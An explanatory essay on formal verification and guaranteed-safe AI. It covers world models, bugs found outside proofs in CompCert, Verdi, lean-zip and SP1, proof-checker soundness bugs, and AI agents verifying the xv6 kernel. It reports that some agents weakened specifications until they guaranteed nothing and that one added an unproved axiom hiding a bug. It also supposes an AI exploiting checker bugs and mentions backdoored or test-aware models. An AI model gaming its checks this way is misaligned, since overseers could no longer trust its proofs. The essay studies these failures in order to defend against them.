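# Where guaranteed-safe AI is most plausible, judged by the history of formal verification

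## What a formal guarantee states and what it assumes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case that a model of the system allows. The system may be a program, a processor design or the controller of a machine. Researchers have built tools for such proofs since the 1960s, and chip designers now use them routinely. Guaranteed-safe AI, a 2024 proposal, would apply the same method to artificial intelligence. An AI system's outputs would take effect only after a separate program had used a mathematical description of the system's surroundings to check that the outputs meet a safety requirement.

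Whether guaranteed-safe AI can work depends a good deal on the domain. Proving something about a pump controller is very different from proving something about an assistant that browses the web. The history of formal verification is good evidence of which domains suit proof, but interpreting it requires care about what a proof establishes and what it assumes.

### Testing and proving a pump limiter

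For example, a small function might sit between a control program and a pump. The program requests a flow rate as a whole number from 0 to $2^{32}-1$ (the range that fits in 32 bits), and the function passes on either the request or a safe maximum. The pump can overshoot its setting by up to 5 units and the pipe tolerates 1,000, so the setting must never exceed 995. A programmer writes the function to return 995 if request + 5 is greater than 1,000, and to return the request otherwise.

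The programmer tries a thousand random requests and the function passes every time. It is nevertheless wrong. Arithmetic on 32-bit numbers wraps round, like a car's odometer, so for the five largest requests the sum comes out between 0 and 4. That is not greater than 1,000, and the function sends the pump a setting of more than four billion. The chance that a thousand random tests hit one of the five bad inputs is about one in 860,000. A thousand clean passes support only the conclusion, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of requests fail, and 0.3% of $2^{32}$ is nearly 13 million requests. (A good tester would try the extreme values and catch this particular bug. But then everything rests on the tester thinking of the right extremes.)

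The repaired function compares the request itself with 995. If the request is greater than 995, the function returns 995. Otherwise, it returns the request, which is at most 995. This argument covers all 4,294,967,296 inputs because it doesn't depend on the request's exact value.

For larger programs, software does this work. Most solvers for fixed-width arithmetic use a method called bit-blasting, according to *DRAT-based Bit-Vector Proofs in CVC4* (2019). The solver treats each of the 32 bits as a true-or-false variable, turns the claim "some request produces a setting above 995" into a problem in Boolean logic, and searches for a solution. For the faulty function, it finds one, which is a request that triggers the bug. For the repaired function, no solution exists, and the solver can write out a proof of this for another program to check.

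A 32-bit input is an easy case because a computer can try every value. The Rust programming language has a test that runs through every 32-bit floating-point number in about an hour. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, exhaustive testing is an exception to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's famous remark that testing can reveal bugs but never rule them out. But it is practical only for small inputs. At the same speed, testing every 64-bit value would take about 490,000 years, and most systems worth worrying about take long sequences of inputs.

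### The general form

The pump proof has the same skeleton as other formal guarantees. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list three things that go into a verifier: a model of the system $S$, a model of its environment $E$, and the property $\Phi$ that the system ought to have. In symbols, the claim is

$$S \parallel E \models \Phi$$

which reads: in every behaviour that $S$ and $E$ can produce together, $\Phi$ holds. The verifier returns yes or no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, a concrete run that breaks the property, and some tools back a yes with a proof that others can check.

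$\Phi$ is the specification, the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Writers on guaranteed-safe AI call $E$ the world model. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that writing $E$ down separately makes the assumptions about the environment explicit. For a device driver, $E$ might be a model of the operating system. For the pump limiter, $E$ is the assumption that requests are 32-bit whole numbers and that the overshoot never exceeds 5.

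A formal guarantee can cover more behaviours than any test campaign could enumerate. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, prove a theorem about xv6, a small Unix-like operating-system kernel. The theorem covers every execution that their model of a RISC-V computer allows, with eight processor cores interleaving their steps in any order, interrupts arriving at any instant and the power failing at any point.

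The proof runs to about 1.6 million lines, much of it written by AI agents, and the two researchers saw no need to inspect it because Rocq had checked it. Rocq is a proof assistant, as are Lean and Isabelle. It contains a small program, called the checker or kernel, that verifies that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. Because checking a proof is separate from finding it, a person or a language model may find it by any means. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) says that users of software verified from source code to executable need to trust only the specification and the checker. They don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, but they do need to trust more than those two things.

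### How a true theorem can fail to protect anyone

A program can satisfy its formal specification without doing what the specification's writer wanted. The repaired limiter never sends a setting above 995, but neither does a function that always returns 0. If the pump carries coolant, stopping it causes an accident that the theorem does not rule out. The developers of seL4, another formally verified operating-system kernel, warn that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". No checker can close this gap, because a checker compares a proof with a formal statement, not with the writer's intentions. The xv6 theorem has a mild version of the problem. It limits which outputs are legal without requiring any output, so a machine that printed nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich deal with this by running the system and watching it print.

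The model can also be wrong. Suppose a valve wears out and the overshoot grows from 5 units to 40. The theorem remains true of the modelled pump, but the real pump no longer matches the model. The model would also be wrong if a maintenance tool wrote settings straight to the pump, bypassing the limiter. A model does not have to be exact to be safe to rely on, but it must not rule out something that can happen. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the 2024 proposal, gives the example of a model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50, which can be accurate without giving the temperature.

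The guarantee also depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to hold in practice but that nobody has proved. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the engineering of verified software, lists three kinds of thing in it: formal models of components such as the processor, components that have no formal model (such as a linker), and the tools that check the proofs. By that definition the world model belongs to the trusted base too, but the rest is easy to forget. For the pump, the rest includes the compiler that turns the proved source code into machine instructions and the memory that holds the number 995.

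The assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* include the correctness of about 340 lines of ARM assembly code and roughly 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as modelled and has not been tampered with, and that attached devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The project presents this list as an advantage because a reviewer can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines, which is fair as long as somebody does review those pieces.

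The checker is usually the smallest concern. seL4's advice to anyone uneasy about the proof is to worry about the assumptions instead. The Lean manual is more cautious about proofs whose author may be trying to cheat, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this group. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool that compares the proved statement with a trusted copy and runs several independently written checkers. The remaining risks include a bug shared by all the checkers and a human mistake in the trusted copy, which would be an error in the specification.

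### The guaranteed-safe AI design

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts an AI system in the place of $S$. Seshia and Wing are among its seventeen authors, which helps explain its resemblance to the earlier formulation.

Engineers begin with the world model, which is formally a function $m$ that takes a state of the world and an action by the AI, and returns a set of probability distributions over the AI's next observation and the world's next state. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because nobody can give reliable probabilities for some things, such as what a particular person will do. The model can instead list a range of possible behaviours, and the verifier must check the specification against all of them.

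The safety specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy $\pi$, the AI's rule for choosing actions. For an AI that runs the pump, the number might be the probability that the pressure stays within its limit for the next hour. The specification should also reflect how much risk society accepts, which, according to the paper, would ideally be decided by collective deliberation.

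The verifier then computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$, or at least confines it to a range, and the system qualifies if the result lies within a permissible set, such as values of at least 0.9999. No output reaches the world without the verifier's approval. The AI can be a black box built by any method, as long as the verifier can show that the system, or the particular output, satisfies the specification in the model.

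After deployment, a monitor looks for signs that the world model is inaccurate. If it finds them, it disables the AI or, where switching off is itself dangerous (as in a moving car), hands over to a trustworthy backup system. Operators can also approve the AI for a limited period and demand fresh verification at the end of it. A small calculation in the paper suggests why they might want to. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved to meet its specification over $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least

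$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

At one step per second and with an $\epsilon$ of one in a million, the assurance is 99.6% for an hour, 92% for a day and under 8% for a month. These figures are lower bounds, since many modelling errors do no harm. Even so, a correct proof can quickly lose its value if the model it relies on is slightly inaccurate.

### From yes/no proofs to bounds on a probability

The word "guarantee" has a range of meanings in this literature. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Level 0 provides nothing quantitative. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly sophisticated tests, ending with tools that monitor a system's internal states while searching for inputs that make it fail. Levels 6 and 7 are methods that would cover every possible input if they ran forever, and level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run. Level 9 provides a sound bound, meaning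 that the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, is no higher than the number given. A yes/no proof is the case where that number is zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. They want level 8 or above for strong guarantees.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives "These two subsystems will never operate at the same time" as an example of a yes/no claim, and "There is at most a 1% chance that this component exceeds 15°C" as an example of a sound bound. An engineer can plan around the bound just as well as the yes/no claim. A guarantee that only converges is much weaker than it sounds. Its current estimate might also be 1%, but it could be missing a whole class of failures that only more computation would reveal.

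The paper also grades the other two components. World models range from none, through an opaque learned simulator, to models that experts have audited or that engineers have verified against the laws of physics. Specifications range from none to a complete encoding of everything humans might want. The scales have to be read together, because a level 9 proof about an opaque simulator holds only for the simulator, and anyone who relies on it is trusting the simulator's training data.

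### Why propose it at all

Researchers want formal guarantees for AI because AI systems accept far more inputs than anyone can try, and people who probe them for dangerous behaviour can miss things. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users found ways round ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. They also cite work showing that a backdoor planted in a model can be cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only while being tested.

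Statistics from ordinary use have limits too. According to the paper, if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would still complete such a trial without a failure about 37% of the time. The estimate also holds only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them. Attackers make the estimate even less reliable because they search for inputs that the testers missed.

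All this makes a strong case that testing can provide only limited assurance, but it does not show that proof can provide more. Critics doubt that it can for general-purpose AI, largely because they doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model. Proponents reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world and that theirs at least puts them in writing. That is true, but the written assumptions may still be false.

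### Questions to put to a domain

So the useful question is where the assumptions are likely to hold. Seshia and colleagues observe that the traditional successes of formal verification, such as device drivers, had a well-defined interface between system and environment, and that engineers could describe the environment by allowing for more than really happens. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* likewise recommends the approach for domains with solid science behind them and little chaotic behaviour. Where security is at stake, the model needs an attacker in it as well, in the form of a threat model, the list of what an attacker can and cannot do. That gives three conditions, which anyone can put to a proposed use as questions:

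- Is the system closed, so that every input and every effect passes through a known and described interface?
- Is the environment accurately modelled, so that the model leaves out nothing relevant that can really happen?
- Is the adversary bounded, so that real attackers can do nothing that the threat model omits?

People must also be able to state the property they want formally. "The setting never exceeds 995" takes one line, but "the chatbot never gives harmful advice" is harder to state because people disagree about what counts as harm. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can also depend on facts far outside the conversation.

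## Closed systems and the bugs found outside their proofs

Researchers have looked for bugs in formally verified software using random tests, code review and, lately, AI agents. Nearly all the bugs they found were outside what the proofs covered, in code next to the verified part, libraries underneath it, or the tools that checked the proof. It therefore matters a great deal where a proof's coverage ends and whether anything important lies outside it.

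### What makes a system closed

A system is closed for a given property if every input that could affect the property, and every effect the property concerns, passes through an interface that the model describes. The interface includes function calls, network packets, files, and resources such as memory. The description must specify what can arrive through each channel, including malformed input, not just that the channel exists.

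Neither size nor isolation determines whether a system is closed. The pump limiter is only a few lines long, but it is open because a maintenance tool can write settings straight to the pump. The xv6 theorem covers a whole modelled computer, and that system is closed. A decompression program can accept files from anyone on the internet and still be closed, provided the model allows every possible sequence of bytes. A laboratory instrument with no network connection is open if its firmware relies on a vendor library whose behaviour nobody has described.

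When $S$ in the claim $S \parallel E \models \Phi$ is one component of a program, the code that calls it and the code it calls both belong to the environment $E$. The prover writes down a precondition $P$ for the calling code $K$ and a contract $A$ for the library code $L$, and then proves

$$(K \models P) \land (L \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (K \parallel S \parallel L \models \Phi)$$

If a caller violates $P$, the left-hand side is false, and the implication is true whatever the program does. The proof doesn't establish that $K$ and $L$ meet the conditions it assumes. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a tool whose specification is a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to a library. The proof covers exactly the calls that the harness makes, so another program that calls the library differently gets no guarantee. Verification of secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside a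 processor, has had the same gap. According to *Cerisier* (2026), earlier work verified parts of the enclave mechanism but not whether applications use it correctly.

Engineers can close such a gap by proving both sides against the same formal contract. *Granite* (2026) does this for a processor. It proves that the circuit meets a contract of about 700 lines, which specifies what each instruction does and what information it leaks. Anyone relying on the processor proof alone has to trust that contract. Once a software proof assumes the same contract, the contract no longer has to be trusted, because an error in it that mattered to the final theorem would make one of the two proofs fail.

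### Errors in the code next to the proof

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that the code it generates behaves as the source program prescribes. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. The hard part of designing Csmith was ensuring that every program had a single correct meaning. The programs can't depend on any of the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour or 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour listed in the C standard, because correct compilers may disagree on them. Each program prints a checksum of its variables when it finishes. The testers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums, and a compiler in the minority was probably wrong.

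In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler silently generated wrong code for some valid program, and CompCert was no exception. Six of its wrong-code bugs were in the unverified front end, which processes the source text before the verified passes begin. One of them made the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)` come out false. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on a number inside an instruction. (The assembler, a later tool in the chain, rejected the oversized numbers, so those two did no silent damage.)

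Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert and found no bugs in the middle of the compiler, where optimisation happens, though they found bugs there in all the other compilers they tested. CompCert's main developer responded to the bug reports by extending the verified portion to some of the conversions that had gone wrong. Later Csmith runs still found milder problems. A comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* mentions missing cases that made the back end of CompCert 2 stop with an internal error, which left the user without a program but emitted no wrong code.

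Distributed systems are a harder test because they must cope with networks, disks and crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across servers. They found 16 bugs by reviewing the code, writing test cases, and running a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered packets, cut disk writes short and made system calls fail.

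| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code between the verified part and the operating system) | 11 | Chapar applied a duplicated packet a second time, overwriting newer data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to execute one request twice |

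Many of the shim bugs were ordinary mistakes about operating systems. Verdi's server was written as if one read from the network would always return a client's whole request. It also deleted its old disk snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps could lose data. A client could inject an extra command by putting a newline inside an argument. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang, even though the systems were designed to survive failures. IronFleet, the system with the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

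The search lasted more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols, the intricate rules by which the servers agree. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The raw counts aren't comparable, since the unverified systems are far larger products with many users, and three verified prototypes are a small sample. But verification could still explain the difference, because a coding error in a verified component survives only if an error in the specification or the verifier hides it, while a coding error in the shim can survive without a second error.

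Chapar's developers replied that their consistency guarantee holds as long as the network has the communication properties their model assumes. They are right about the theorem, but the servers sent updates over UDP, a protocol that can drop and duplicate packets, so the real network did not have those properties.

### Errors underneath the proof

One of Verdi's crashes came from code that a tool had generated from the verified part. A recursive function ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not model, when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind. A proof can cover such limits. For example, IronFleet's developers bounded the size of the server's state and proved that its messages always fit in a network packet.

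The same kind of gap appeared in 2026 in lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems states that, for any data $d$ smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level $\ell$,

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an attempt to break it. The tester stripped out the theorems and documentation, so that the attacker, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude, would not give up on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 executions. It found no memory errors in the application code written in Lean, and two faults elsewhere.

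One fault was in the module that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs about it. The module used the file size stated in the archive's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that allocates memory for Lean programs. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime requests $24 + n$. When $n = 2^{64}-1$, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program then tries to read a huge amount of data into a 23-byte space. The faulty pump limiter had the same kind of mistake. Every version of Lean 4 up to that date had the bug in its runtime.

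The clean result for the Lean code is impressive, but it supports the round-trip theorem less than the number of executions suggests. The theorem covers only archives that lean-zip's own compressor produced, so it does not apply to maliciously crafted ones. The absence of memory errors on such inputs is probably due more to Lean's type system, which rules out many of the mistakes that C permits. In an assessment of the code quoted on kirancodes.me, the agent gives the type system much of the credit.

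### Inputs that the theorem leaves out

A theorem can also fail to cover some real inputs because they do not satisfy one of its hypotheses. Succinct Labs' SP1 Hypercube is a zero-knowledge virtual machine. It runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, which others can check without running it again. It records the run as tables of numbers that must satisfy certain equations. Each set of equations, called a "chip", covers a group of instructions. In October 2025 Succinct announced that it and a team from Nethermind had used Lean to verify 62 instructions against the official specification of the RISC-V processor architecture.

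Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, explains that each theorem covers a single instruction. If a row of the table satisfies the equations and matches the machine's state before the instruction, then the state afterwards is the one that RISC-V prescribes. This property, soundness, prevents anyone from passing off a wrong result for that step. The theorems do not establish completeness, which would mean that the equations accept every correct run. Succinct's announcement also listed things that remained unproved, including the consistency of memory and the mechanism that joins statements about different chips.

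The bug was in a jump instruction called JALR. RISC-V requires the machine to add two numbers, set the lowest bit of the sum to zero and jump to the resulting address. SP1 didn't set the lowest bit to zero, and it required the sum to be a multiple of 4. If the sum is 4,097, a correct machine jumps to 4,096, but SP1's prover crashed. The JALR theorem assumed that the unmodified sum is a multiple of 4, so it was true but didn't cover this case. RISC-V's standard test suite exposed the bug, which caused one of only two failures in 64 tests. Compilers rarely produce such jumps, but an attacker might have used one to stop the prover. Succinct fixed the bug in its next release.

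Alex Hicks then used an AI agent to audit the goals and assumptions of the remaining theorems. The theorem for one instruction, SLTI, assumed that the same table entry was both 0 and 1. No row can satisfy that, so the theorem applied to no rows. A proof checker accepts such a theorem because anything follows from contradictory assumptions. The instruction itself turned out to be correct. Four of the load instructions had theorems that compared them with the wrong operation, all six load theorems relied on unfinished proofs, and three instructions had no theorem. By Gunton's count, 51 of the 62 claimed instructions had complete, correct proofs.

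### Errors in the checker

Everything so far assumes that a checker accepts only valid proofs. A bug that lets it accept a false statement is called a soundness bug, and a run of them appeared in 2026. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers say they had a fix ready an hour after the report, in an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

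The bug concerned data types defined inside other data types. The kernel handles these by building an auxiliary type. Any parameter that the definition never used disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked it. An author could put an ill-formed expression in that parameter and derive a contradiction from it. The Lean release notes (2026) say the exploit worked even through comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for proofs whose author might be cheating.

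Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) had fixed it on 22 July. That bug did not affect comparator, but the August release fixed several more, including another that did (Lean 2026). *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports three further soundness fixes in version 4.34.0, after adversarial testing by AI. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* describes using an AI model to look for soundness bugs in five other popular tools. The model found confirmed bugs in z3, Rocq, Kani and Verus, but none in ACL2. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing has also exposed soundness bugs in commercial checkers that chip companies rely on to approve designs.

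Most of these bugs pose little risk to people who write proofs honestly. To trigger the July bug, someone had to send a definition directly to the kernel, since Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the error. But an AI system under pressure to get its proofs accepted might exploit such bugs, and developers of guaranteed-safe AI have to plan for that.

The usual defence is a second checker, written independently, and the Collatz affair is decent evidence for it. The false proof also passed nanoda, a checker written in Rust by Chris Bailey, but only an old version, through an unrelated bug that Bailey's project had fixed a week before the Lean report. The proof had to exploit two different bugs at once, and an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped it. The defence depends heavily on real independence, though. A third checker, lean4lean, which Lean's public listing of checkers describes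 as derived from the kernel and not really independent, had the same bug as the kernel.

Compilers offer some indirect evidence. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer to a Csmith program, although an earlier experiment with independently written programs had found many shared errors. Csmith's programs were random, however, whereas a dishonest prover would search for a proof that fools both checkers. Running a second checker such as nanoda makes that search harder, but nanoda is optional in Lean's *Comparator* documentation.

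### Is a verified part of an unverified product a success?

If an attacker used the 156-byte archive to take down a file-sharing service that includes lean-zip, one could still call the verification a success, because the compression code had no known fault and the proofs never covered the archive reader. Verification also leaves testers less code to worry about. In the distributed systems, the interface code that contained the bugs was typically a few hundred lines long, and the toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built to test it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Developers can then extend the proofs to the weak spots, as CompCert's developers did.

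The other answer is that customers depend on the whole service. A correct decompressor doesn't help them when the service is down, and an attacker needs only one way in. Calling software "verified" may even do harm if it persuades people to skip other checks. Gunton warns that many technical readers think formal verification makes other security analysis unnecessary, and criticises Succinct's announcement for significant misleading statements.

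CompCert, Verdi and lean-zip are all evidence that proof removes bugs from the code it covers. But guaranteed-safe AI is supposed to guarantee effects on the world, so for that purpose the examples have to be judged as whole products. CompCert still does well by this standard, because its theorem covers most of what its users want done. Verdi does badly, because its users want a service that keeps running and its unverified shim could bring the service down.

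### What a domain needs to count as closed

Engineers must be able to list every channel through which the system affects the property or the world affects the system, including easily overlooked ones such as stack memory and disk space. They must describe how each channel fails as well as how it works, since the distributed systems failed on dropped packets and half-finished writes. Something must also enforce this description, such as a proof about the neighbouring code or a run-time check that rejects bad input before it reaches the verified part. For example, lean-zip's archive reader could have compared the stated size with the file's length. The checking tools belong on the list too, and they should report failure whenever anything unexpected happens, which IronFleet's build tool did not do.

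Few existing products meet this standard, but designers can choose to build ones that do. Commenting on *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala recommends enlarging well-encapsulated systems so that fewer components stay outside. For example, reconstructing the requirements for an old nuclear plant's control software may be harder than having AI redesign the whole plant around the simpler specification of producing electricity safely. The idea is attractive for software, where proving two components together can remove the need to trust the contract between them. But the outermost interface always remains. *Granite* still depends on a model of the external world, even after its proofs have eliminated the processor's circuitry from the trusted base.

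## AI-generated code and AI-written proofs

Code is better suited to formal proof than most of what AI systems produce. Processor instructions have exact specifications, and an ordinary program affects the world only through a documented set of system calls. The obstacle used to be labour, because experts had to write the proofs by hand. In 2026 AI agents began writing more proofs than any team of people could, and most of the remaining human work is deciding what to prove.

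### How the loop works

A developer describes in English what a program should do. An AI agent translates the description into a formal specification, writes the code, and writes a proof that the code meets the specification. A proof assistant checks the proof and reports any step that fails. The agent then revises the proof or the code and tries again. Once the proof assistant accepts the proof, the developer needs to read only the specification and the assumptions.

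A wrong proof does no harm in this loop, since the checker rejects it and the only cost is computing time. A wrong specification is different. Suppose the developer asks for a function $f$ that sorts a list, and the agent formalises the request as

$$\forall x.\ \mathrm{sorted}(f(x))$$

which reads: for every list $x$, the output is in ascending order. A function that discards its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no items out of order. The right specification adds that the output is a rearrangement of the input:

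$$\forall x.\ \mathrm{sorted}(f(x)) \land \mathrm{perm}(x, f(x))$$

The checker will accept a valid proof of either statement. The first is much easier to prove, so an agent that keeps trying until something passes may well end up proving that one.

The part that people have to read can be small. *libshrincs* (2026) describes a C implementation of a digital signature scheme with a security proof in Rocq. One command checks the proofs in about four minutes on a laptop. Another rejects unfinished proofs and any unproved assumption not on an approved list. For the cryptographic part, a reviewer can then concentrate on a few hundred lines containing the assumptions about how hard the underlying hash functions are to attack, the definition of an unforgeable signature, and the theorem.

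Someone still has to read those few hundred lines carefully. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Its developers used Lean to prove that their reference verifier accepts only what the soundness theorem covers. But the design exists in three versions (a paper, a Lean protocol and the running code), and Anthropic does not promise that all three agree. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand. The fast C++ verifier for everyday use agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof, but no theorem guarantees that they always agree.

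### Where specifications for code come from

Few developers write formal specifications, but many projects already contain something that an agent can turn into one. A fuzz harness, which feeds test inputs to a library, is a good example. The specification replaces the inputs that somebody happened to try with all inputs up to some size. For a harness $h$ and an input $b$:

$$\forall b.\ |b| < 64\ \mathrm{MB} \Rightarrow h(b)\ \text{exits normally}$$

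EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove statements of this kind. A normal exit here means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. More than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ inputs fit under the limit, so testing could never cover them all. The method is attractive because nobody has to work out what the library is meant to do. For the same reason, it guarantees rather little, since an image decoder that turned every picture black would still pass.

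Cryptographers usually ask for more than this. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* lists three properties that the company proved about its code for ML-KEM, a method of agreeing secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. The code never panics (Rust's term for stopping on an unrecoverable error), computes the right answer, and doesn't reveal secrets through its timing. Cryspen also helped the developers of the messaging app Signal verify that their new protocol code doesn't panic. An agent can write the no-panic specification for almost any Rust program, but proving that a program computes the right answer requires somebody to specify what that answer is.

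An existing program can serve as the specification for new code. If a developer rewrites a function in another language, the specification is that the old and new versions agree on every input. Theorem's *lf-lean* applies this idea to translation between proof assistants. The tool rocq-dove takes Rocq source code and generates the theorem that any valid Lean translation must satisfy. AI models then translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook, with about two person-days of human effort. Theorem estimates that translating them by hand would have taken about 2.75 person-years.

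Theorem argues that much feature work in large codebases also preserves existing behaviour, so specifications for new features often follow from old ones. That seems right for refactoring and porting. Old specifications help less when a change is meant to make the program behave differently. Code verified against a reference program can also reproduce that program's bugs.

Some programs come in pairs that undo each other, such as an encoder and a decoder. The lean-zip theorem specifies such a pair by requiring decompression to restore whatever the compressor was given. This specification takes one line and needs no knowledge of the compression format, but it doesn't require any compression. Two functions that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it, so a careful developer would want a second property, such as that the output conforms to the published format.

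Published standards are the richest source of specifications. The company Axiom wanted to verify circuits that compute two widely used hash functions, Keccak and SHA-256, inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. Its engineers translated the relevant documents from the US standards institute NIST into Lean, down to the individual constants, and had an agent prove that the circuits match the translation. People audited the translation against the published text, because any error in it would have become an error in the specification. This work is modest for a hash function but grows with the length of the document. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* mentions a 1,500-page specification that one company turned into 16,000 lines of trusted code.

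Other rules exist only in comments. Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" to switch off some of the compiler's checks. The conditions that keep such code safe usually appear beside it in English, so no tool can check them. Unsafe code accounts for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software, according to Lean (2026). A Google team is building a tool, Anneal, that lets developers write those conditions as Lean specifications in the same comments.

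### The xv6 kernel

xv6, the small Unix-like kernel introduced earlier, is a teaching system, and nobody designed it for verification. Apart from bug fixes and a few other small changes, Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified it as they found it. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 processor instructions, and the theorem is about those instructions, not the source code. A compiler bug that broke the kernel would therefore make the proof fail instead of slipping past it.

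At that level, a small edit to the source can shift addresses throughout the compiled kernel and break proofs unrelated to the edit. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would put up with this, but agents repaired the proofs within several hours each time.

The project took 102 days, including the time spent developing a framework for reasoning about the hardware. Many copies of Claude Code worked in parallel, each on its own copy of the files. They were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but bad at inventing useful abstractions. For the file system, for example, they described everything in terms of raw disk blocks, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. They finished them after the two researchers made them introduce the concepts of a file record, a directory and a directory tree.

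The work exposed 11 bugs, ten in the kernel and one in the accompanying search program grep. One of the kernel bugs could occur when one process deleted a file while another created one. The kernel marked the deleted file's record on disk as free and only later reduced its count of processes using the record, without holding a lock between the two steps. In that interval, a second process could claim the record for a new file and immediately delete that file, leaving the final clean-up to the first process, which had already finished its own. The record then stayed unusable until the next reboot. A tester would have to hit that very short interval to see the bug. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were unsure of their fix at first because it broke a convention that the rest of the file system followed. They added it to the public version of xv6 only after the proof succeeded.

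The theorem has large gaps. It includes no liveness property (a guarantee that something eventually happens), and it does not rule out data leaks between processes. If a user overwrites the command shell, the theorem's guarantees still hold for the kernel but no longer cover what appears on the screen.

The most useful part of the paper for guaranteed-safe AI may be its account of the agents' failures. Early in the project, each function's specification and proof were in the same file, and agents often changed a specification to make its proof easier, sometimes until the specification guaranteed nothing. One agent, asked to prove a function that allocates file records, missed a bug in the function and ended up altering the kernel and adding an unproved axiom that hid the problem.

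Several defences worked. The researchers moved specifications into separate files, which made clear to the agents what to leave alone. An automatic job listed every axiom that the main theorem depended on. The structure of the proof also helped. If function G relies on a guarantee about function F, and an agent deletes that guarantee to make F easier to prove, the proof of G breaks. Weak specifications inside the system therefore tend to show up as broken proofs, so people can concentrate on the outermost theorem.

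No further theorem can expose a mistake in the outermost theorem in that way. At one stage, Rocq had accepted the project's theorem on crash safety, the property that files survive a power failure. The theorem assumed that every reboot restored the disk to its original contents, so it established nothing about the files a user had saved. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. They learned of the problem near the end, when they told an agent to archive the finished projects and the agent replied that this one wasn't finished. They then proved a proper version. Two experts in verified file systems had nearly relied on the faulty theorem, which suggests that the advice to "just read the specification" is harder to follow than it sounds.

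### Proofs for 123 libraries

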